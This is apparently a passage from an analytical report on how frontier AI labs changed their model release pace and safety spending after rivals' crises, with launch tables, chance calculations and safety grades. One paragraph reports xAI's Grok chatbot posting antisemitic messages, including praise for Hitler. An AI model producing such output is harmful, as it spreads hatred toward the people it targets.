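David Sacks, a former Trump official, suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted regulations that would keep out smaller competitors. He dared them to pace development without waiting for the government and wrote, "If you don't, we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". By December Anthropic had partly met that challenge with a six-week delay that its competitors did not have to share. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei also opposed using a federal law to override most state AI safety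 laws or to shield companies from lawsuits. A company seeking favorable regulation would probably have wanted both. But the strongest limits Amodei proposed, including the wait of 60 to 90 days, would apply only once the law bound his rivals too.

Martin sees the labs' reluctance to go further alone as a prisoner's dilemma. Competition law adds to the problem, because an agreement between rivals to delay products can look like an illegal agreement to restrict supply. Altman said OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before working on safety, which is true of its own tests and monitoring. A joint promise by OpenAI and Anthropic to delay training would carry more legal risk, which gives the labs a stronger excuse to postpone the step that most needs coordination.

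## Release pace and safety spending compared across the cases

Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk endorsed slower development on September 12, 2026, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each launched a new model within the next three weeks. A dated list of launches can help show whether a crisis at one lab made the others speed up or slow down. Safety staff and budgets would measure caution more directly, but there is much less public information about them.

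### The launches

We count a launch when a lab first offers customers a new general-purpose text model in its main series, even if only selected customers get access. Models released on the same day count as one launch. Smaller and cheaper versions count, but image, voice, robotics and cybersecurity models do not. We also leave out updates that keep the same version name, and side series such as Google's Gemma.

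Most release dates up to mid-August 2026 come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. For later models, we used Google's notes for developers, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Anthropic's *Release notes* and a list kept by the marketing firm Evertune. We added four models that these lists omit: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Grok-1, Grok-1.5 and Grok 4.1.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
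|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 6) | Claude 2 (Jul 11), Claude Instant (Aug 9), Claude 2.1 (Nov 21) | Gemini 1.0 Pro (Dec 13) | Llama 2 (Jul 18) | Grok-1 (early Nov) |
| Jan–Jun 2024 | GPT-4o (May 13) | Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet (Feb 29), 3 Haiku (Mar 7), 3.5 Sonnet (Jun 20) | 1.0 Ultra (Feb), 1.5 Pro (Apr 9), 1.5 Flash (May 10) | Llama 3 (Apr 18) | Grok-1.5 (Mar) |
| Jul–Dec 2024 | GPT-4o mini (Jul 18), o1-preview (Sep 12), o1 (Dec 17) | 3.5 Haiku (Oct 22) | 1.5 Flash-8B (Oct 3), 2.0 Flash (Dec 11), 2.0 Flash Thinking (Dec 19) | Llama 3.1 (Jul 23), 3.2 (Sep 24), 3.3 (Dec 6) | Grok-2 (Aug 13) |
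| Jan–Jun 2025 | o3-mini (Jan 31), GPT-4.5 (Feb 27), GPT-4.1 (Apr 14), o3 (Apr 16), o3-pro (Jun 10) | 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 24), Claude 4 (May 22) | 2.0 Pro (Feb 5), 2.5 Pro (Mar 25), 2.5 Flash (Apr 17), 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 17) | Llama 4 (Apr 5) | Grok 3 (Apr 9), Grok-3 mini (Jun 24) |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | GPT-5 (Aug 7), GPT-5 Pro (Oct 7), 5.1 (Nov 13), 5.2 (Dec 11) | Opus 4.1 (Aug 5), Sonnet 4.5 (Sep 29), Haiku 4.5 (Oct 15), Opus 4.5 (Nov 24) | 3 Pro (Nov 18), 3 Flash (Dec 17) | None | Grok 4 (Jul 9), 4 Fast (Sep 19), 4.1 (Nov) |
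| Jan–Jun 2026 | 5.3 Codex (Feb 5), 5.3 Instant (Mar 3), 5.4 (Mar 5), 5.4 mini (Mar 17), 5.5 (Apr 23), 5.5 Instant (May 5), 5.6 (Jun 26) | Opus 4.6 (Feb 5), Sonnet 4.6 (Feb 17), Mythos preview (Apr 7), Opus 4.7 (Apr 16), Opus 4.8 (May 28), Fable 5 (Jun 9), Sonnet 5 (Jun 30) | 3.1 Pro (Feb 19), 3.1 Flash-Lite (Mar 3), 3.5 Flash (May 19) | Muse Spark (Apr 8) | Grok 4.20 (Feb 17), 4.3 (Apr 17) |
| Jul–Dec 5, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (early Sep), 6 Sol and Luna (Sep 22), 6.1 Sol (Sep 29), 6.2 (Nov) | Opus 5 (Jul 24), Fable 5.1 (Sep 1), Opus 5.5 (Sep 22), Sonnet 5.5 (Sep 28), Haiku 5.5 (Oct 7), Fable 5.2 (by Nov 9) | 3.6 Flash (Jul 21), 3.7 Flash (Aug 13), 3.8 Flash (Sep 2), 4 Argon (Sep 30), 4 Carbon (Oct 28), 4 Hydrogen (Nov 12), 4 Neon (Nov 18) | Muse Spark 1.1 (Jul 9), 1.2 (Aug 5), 1.3 (Sep 2), Wonder (Oct 12), Ember (by Nov 9) | Grok 4.5 (Jul 8), 4.6 (Aug 12) |

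Some of these dates are later than the model's public launch because Epoch AI often records the day developers got access. For Grok 3, that was almost two months after the launch. The lists for xAI are the least complete, so its count for autumn 2026 may be too low.

### Before and after five crises

The next table compares each rival's launches in the 90 days ending on the day of a crisis with those in the 90 days after. The last window ends on December 5, two days short of the full 90.

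| Crisis | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal, Nov 17, 2023 | In crisis | 0, then 1 | 0, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 0 |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, May 17, 2024 | In crisis | 2, then 1 | 2, then 0 | 1, then 1 | 1, then 1 |
| Anthropic's dropped promise, Feb 24, 2026 | 2, then 5 | In crisis | 2, then 2 | 0, then 1 | 1, then 1 |
| Hugging Face breach, Jul 21, 2026 | In crisis | 3, then 5 | 2, then 3 | 1, then 3 | 1, then 1 |
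| Coxon's resignation, Sep 8, 2026 | 2, then 3 | In crisis | 3, then 4 | 3, then 2 | 2, then 0 |

Rivals launched more often after the crisis in nine of the 20 comparisons, less often in five and equally often in six. To judge whether a single change is meaningful, we can compare it with what chance alone would produce. If launches occur at random at a steady average rate, and *m* are expected in a period, the chance of exactly *k* is e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!. A lab that averages one launch every 60 days would be expected to launch 1.5 times in 90 days, but there is a 22% chance that it won't launch at all. A 90-day stop would be surprising only if the lab had been expected to launch about three times, in which case the chance of no launches is 5%. Google's lack of launches after May 2024 is therefore not evidence that it had become more careful.

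OpenAI's launches rose from two to five after February 2026, the largest increase in the table. If each of those seven launches was equally likely to fall before or after the crisis, five or more would come after it 23% of the time. The extra launches were mostly smaller versions. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability, and OpenAI set a new high on it twice in the 90 days before February 24 and twice in the 90 days after.

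The rows total 29 launches before the crises and 36 after, an increase of 24%. But labs were already releasing models faster every year. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) uses a public tracker of ten developers and finds that the industry's pace roughly quadrupled in two years. The midpoints of each case's before and after windows are 90 days apart, and growth at that rate would raise the count by about 19% over that period, from 29 launches to 34 or 35. The July and September windows also overlap, so some launches count twice, once as a response to the breach and once as part of the baseline for Coxon's resignation.

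The index provides another check because it measures how good the models were as well as how many came out. Epoch AI finds that the best available model has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, along a roughly straight line. Claude Fable 5, which set the latest high in the data, sat close to that line. It came out in June 2026, more than three months after Anthropic dropped its promise and lost its government business. Neither event seems to have changed the pace at the frontier enough for outsiders to detect.

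Launch counts also may not reflect real restraint. During its second pause, from September 20 to October 1, 2026, OpenAI launched new models on September 22 and 29. It had presumably finished developing them before the pause. Anthropic made more launches in the 90 days after the breach than in the 90 days before, although it had paused some of its training that summer. A pause in training should affect launch counts months later, if at all, and by then another crisis may have begun.

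Rivals had their clearest opportunity in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended Fable 5, the best public model. The suspension began on June 12, three days after the model's launch, and ended on July 1. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the US Commerce Department had ordered it under export-control rules. The other four labs made seven launches in the 90 days to July 21, an average of about 1.5 every 19 days. During the 19-day suspension they made one, OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners.

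### Google's four models in seven weeks

Google's autumn launches look more like opportunism. It released four Gemini 4 models between September 30 and November 18, starting 22 days after Coxon's resignation and 18 days after Hassabis publicly supported the direction of Amodei's essay. A lab that normally launches once every 60 days would launch four or more times in seven weeks only about 1% of the time.

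But Google's usual pace was faster than that. In the year before Argon, it released nine general-purpose Gemini models on eight dates, an average of one launch every 46 days. At that rate, Google would be expected to make 1.07 launches in seven weeks, and the chance of four or more would be 2.4%.

Even this figure understates how likely such a burst was, because we picked the seven weeks after seeing the models and started counting with one of them. A fairer measure is the chance that at least three more launches would follow within seven weeks of a given launch, which is about 9% at Google's average rate. Google had also sped up before either crisis could have affected its development work. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) describes a run of small, fast models launched from May 19 to September 2, an average of 35 days apart. At that pace, the chance is 16%.

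The formula also assumes that each launch is independent of the last, but labs usually release related models together. Google Cloud's notes describe Carbon as a model for complex work, Hydrogen as a model for speed and efficiency, and Neon as a fast model for coding and reasoning. All three have the same input and output length limits and share many features. Anthropic released the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5 within 15 days in September and October. Counting Fable 5.1, it made four launches in 36 days, a faster burst than Google's. Anthropic was the lab in crisis for most of that period, so a burst of releases does not by itself suggest that a lab is exploiting a competitor's trouble.

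Google's flagship was also overdue. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June, but Google had not released it by September 3. Shao cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google discarded internal candidates because they did not improve enough on the Flash models. Gemini 3.5 Pro does not appear in Google's developer notes up to October 13, when Google made Argon generally available. Argon seems to have taken its place, so part of the autumn burst of releases was probably work that Google had meant to release in the summer.

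Google was also working on its next generation of models by then. 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) reports that Google first mentioned Gemini 4 when it announced Gemini 3.6 Flash, and described its "most ambitious pre-training run yet". That announcement came on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed the breach and seven weeks before Coxon resigned, so Google could hardly have started the project in response to either event.

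The pressure on Google came mainly from rivals' better products. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in early September, its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote "gemini who?" on X. At the time, Google's best model ranked tenth on an index run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* quotes one Google DeepMind employee as saying "We're behind" and another as saying the company had neglected coding agents while it defended its search business against ChatGPT. By April, Google had set up a special team to improve its coding models, with co-founder Sergey Brin directly involved.

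Google may also have become faster at making models. It said that AI agents working in long loops had evaluated and refined Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small models need less computing power to modify, so several teams can try different ideas at once. They also need less to run, which helps a company short of computing power. These explanations don't depend on events at Anthropic or OpenAI.

We think a late flagship and a new product cycle explain Google's burst of launches better than opportunism does, though Google might still have chosen the dates with its rivals' troubles in mind. It first offered Argon only to vetted cybersecurity defenders, then released it to everyone else 13 days later. Carbon also took 13 days to go from selected users to general release. A company rushing to win over a competitor's worried customers would have had reason to skip the limited release, unless government review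 required it.

### What a response to a rival's product looks like

Labs have reacted much more openly to rivals' products than to rivals' governance crises. The best-known examples are two "code reds", one at Google after ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and one at OpenAI three years later. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) compares the two.

Google's leaders feared that ChatGPT threatened its search engine, and the pressure apparently led Google to release a chatbot it did not consider ready. Pichai later said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched the chatbot a few months later, because it "still had a lot of issues". After the first Gemini model came out in December 2023, Google faced complaints about historically inaccurate images, and its AI search summaries included advice to eat glue.

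Google's release of Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, triggered a "code red" at OpenAI. Altman declared it in a staff memo thirteen days later to move more resources to ChatGPT. He delayed other projects, including the company's advertising plans, and promised a new reasoning model for the following week. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, twenty-three days after Gemini 3. 9to5Mac calls it the "code red" model and describes it as a response to Gemini.

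OpenAI released GPT-5.2 28 days after its previous launch. The two gaps before that were 61 and 37 days, so this one was shorter, but not unusually so. OpenAI must have trained the model before the memo, since Altman said it already beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. The memo is much better evidence than the release date because it names the competitor and lists the projects to be delayed.

No lab is known to have given a similar order to speed up because of another lab's governance crisis. In the closest parallel, Anthropic became more careful, stopping its cybersecurity tests two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. A competitor's better model directly threatens a lab's revenue, and managers know roughly how to respond. They have much less to act on when another lab has a boardroom dispute or a resignation.

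### The Grok scandal of July 2025

We may be overestimating the effect of governance crises by studying the ones that drew a visible response. The Grok scandal of July 2025 is a useful check because it was a serious public failure at a frontier lab, and rivals did little that outsiders could see. On July 8, xAI's chatbot posted antisemitic messages on X, including praise for Hitler, and xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the next day.

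Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI that month for releasing Grok 4 without documenting its safety tests. It is uncertain whether any rival did more than comment. A lab could have tightened its own filters against hateful output without announcing it, and this would not show in launch dates. From the 90 days before July 8 to the 90 days after, OpenAI's launches fell from three to one, Google's fell from two to none and Anthropic's rose from one to two, while Meta had none in either period. These changes are too small to distinguish from chance.

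Rivals could be expected to respond weakly to xAI's crisis, because customers could blame choices that were particular to xAI. The company had marketed Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative to other chatbots, and *What to Expect from Grok in 2026* mentions a "fun mode", since removed, that encouraged provocative answers. By contrast, every frontier lab ran tests like the one behind the Hugging Face breach. If rivals change their conduct mainly when they share the fault, the breach is atypical and a poor guide to the effects of other crises.

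### Safety staff, computing power and money

A lab could respond to a rival's crisis by spending more on safety without changing its launches. The figures that would show this are scattered, and few include data from both before and after a crisis.

The best before-and-after count of staff is Kokotajlo's estimate of departures from OpenAI in 2024, but it covers the lab in crisis, not a rival. Anthropic moved engineers to security work in 2026, but the move began before the breach. The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI in mid-2026.

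Google's figures cover AI staff in general. The company told Axios that fewer of them left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job accepted it. But several employees, including Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said publicly that they had resigned over Google's April agreement to let the military use its technology. Google signed that agreement within about two months of the ban on Anthropic, so a rival that moved closer to the Pentagon lost some staff as a result. Google disputes that the agreement caused large numbers of people to leave.

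Information on computing power is no better. Epoch AI estimates how much each of the five labs uses in total, but these totals don't show how much safety researchers get. OpenAI's 20% pledge, which it reportedly never kept, came before all of these crises. The company has not said what share of its computing power its new monitoring uses.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation and related work over five years, which is the clearest spending figure in these cases. If Anthropic spread $1 billion evenly, it would spend $200 million a year. That is roughly 0.4% of its annualized revenue of about $46 billion, based on revenue of more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. This investment is only one part of Anthropic's safety spending, and without figures for the rest we cannot tell whether the total rose.

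Independent grades are a partial substitute. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies about twice a year. The July 2026 edition used evidence gathered up to June 3, so a comparison with the previous edition, from December 2025, covers Anthropic's dropped promise and its dispute with the Pentagon, but not the breach.

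| Lab | December 2025 | July 2026 | What the 2026 edition noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Strong transparency, but a retreat from its promise to pause |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Strong outside testing, but leaders can overrule the safety advisory group |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | A broader safety framework, but weaker promises to pause |
| Meta | D | D+ | A more detailed safety framework |
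| xAI | D | F | Little link between danger thresholds and decisions to release |

After February, Meta's overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index rose, OpenAI's and xAI's fell, and Google DeepMind's stayed the same. Small changes may also come from the grading itself, since the 2026 edition added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave no company more than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very powerful AI. The best grade in that category in 2026 was a D+.

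The 2026 edition does contain one finding consistent with laxity spreading between labs. It concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger threshold, and that some had made the promise depend on competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel thought these changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

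The index's summary does not date each lab's change, so it does not show which labs followed others. OpenAI added its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026, so Anthropic cannot have started the trend. If Google DeepMind and Meta loosened their promises after Anthropic did, they may have followed it. If they did so earlier, all four labs were probably responding to the same competition. The labs also published fuller frameworks in the same months because legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching, so a framework could become longer and less binding at the same time.

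To measure how a crisis affects safety spending, we would need each rival's safety budget, the number of its safety staff and the share of its computing power they use, for several quarters before and after the crisis. The labs do not publish these figures on a common basis, and to do so they would first have to agree on what counts as safety work. An engineer who stops hackers from stealing a model and a researcher who studies whether it deceives people may both qualify, so a lab could appear to double its effort just by changing the definition.
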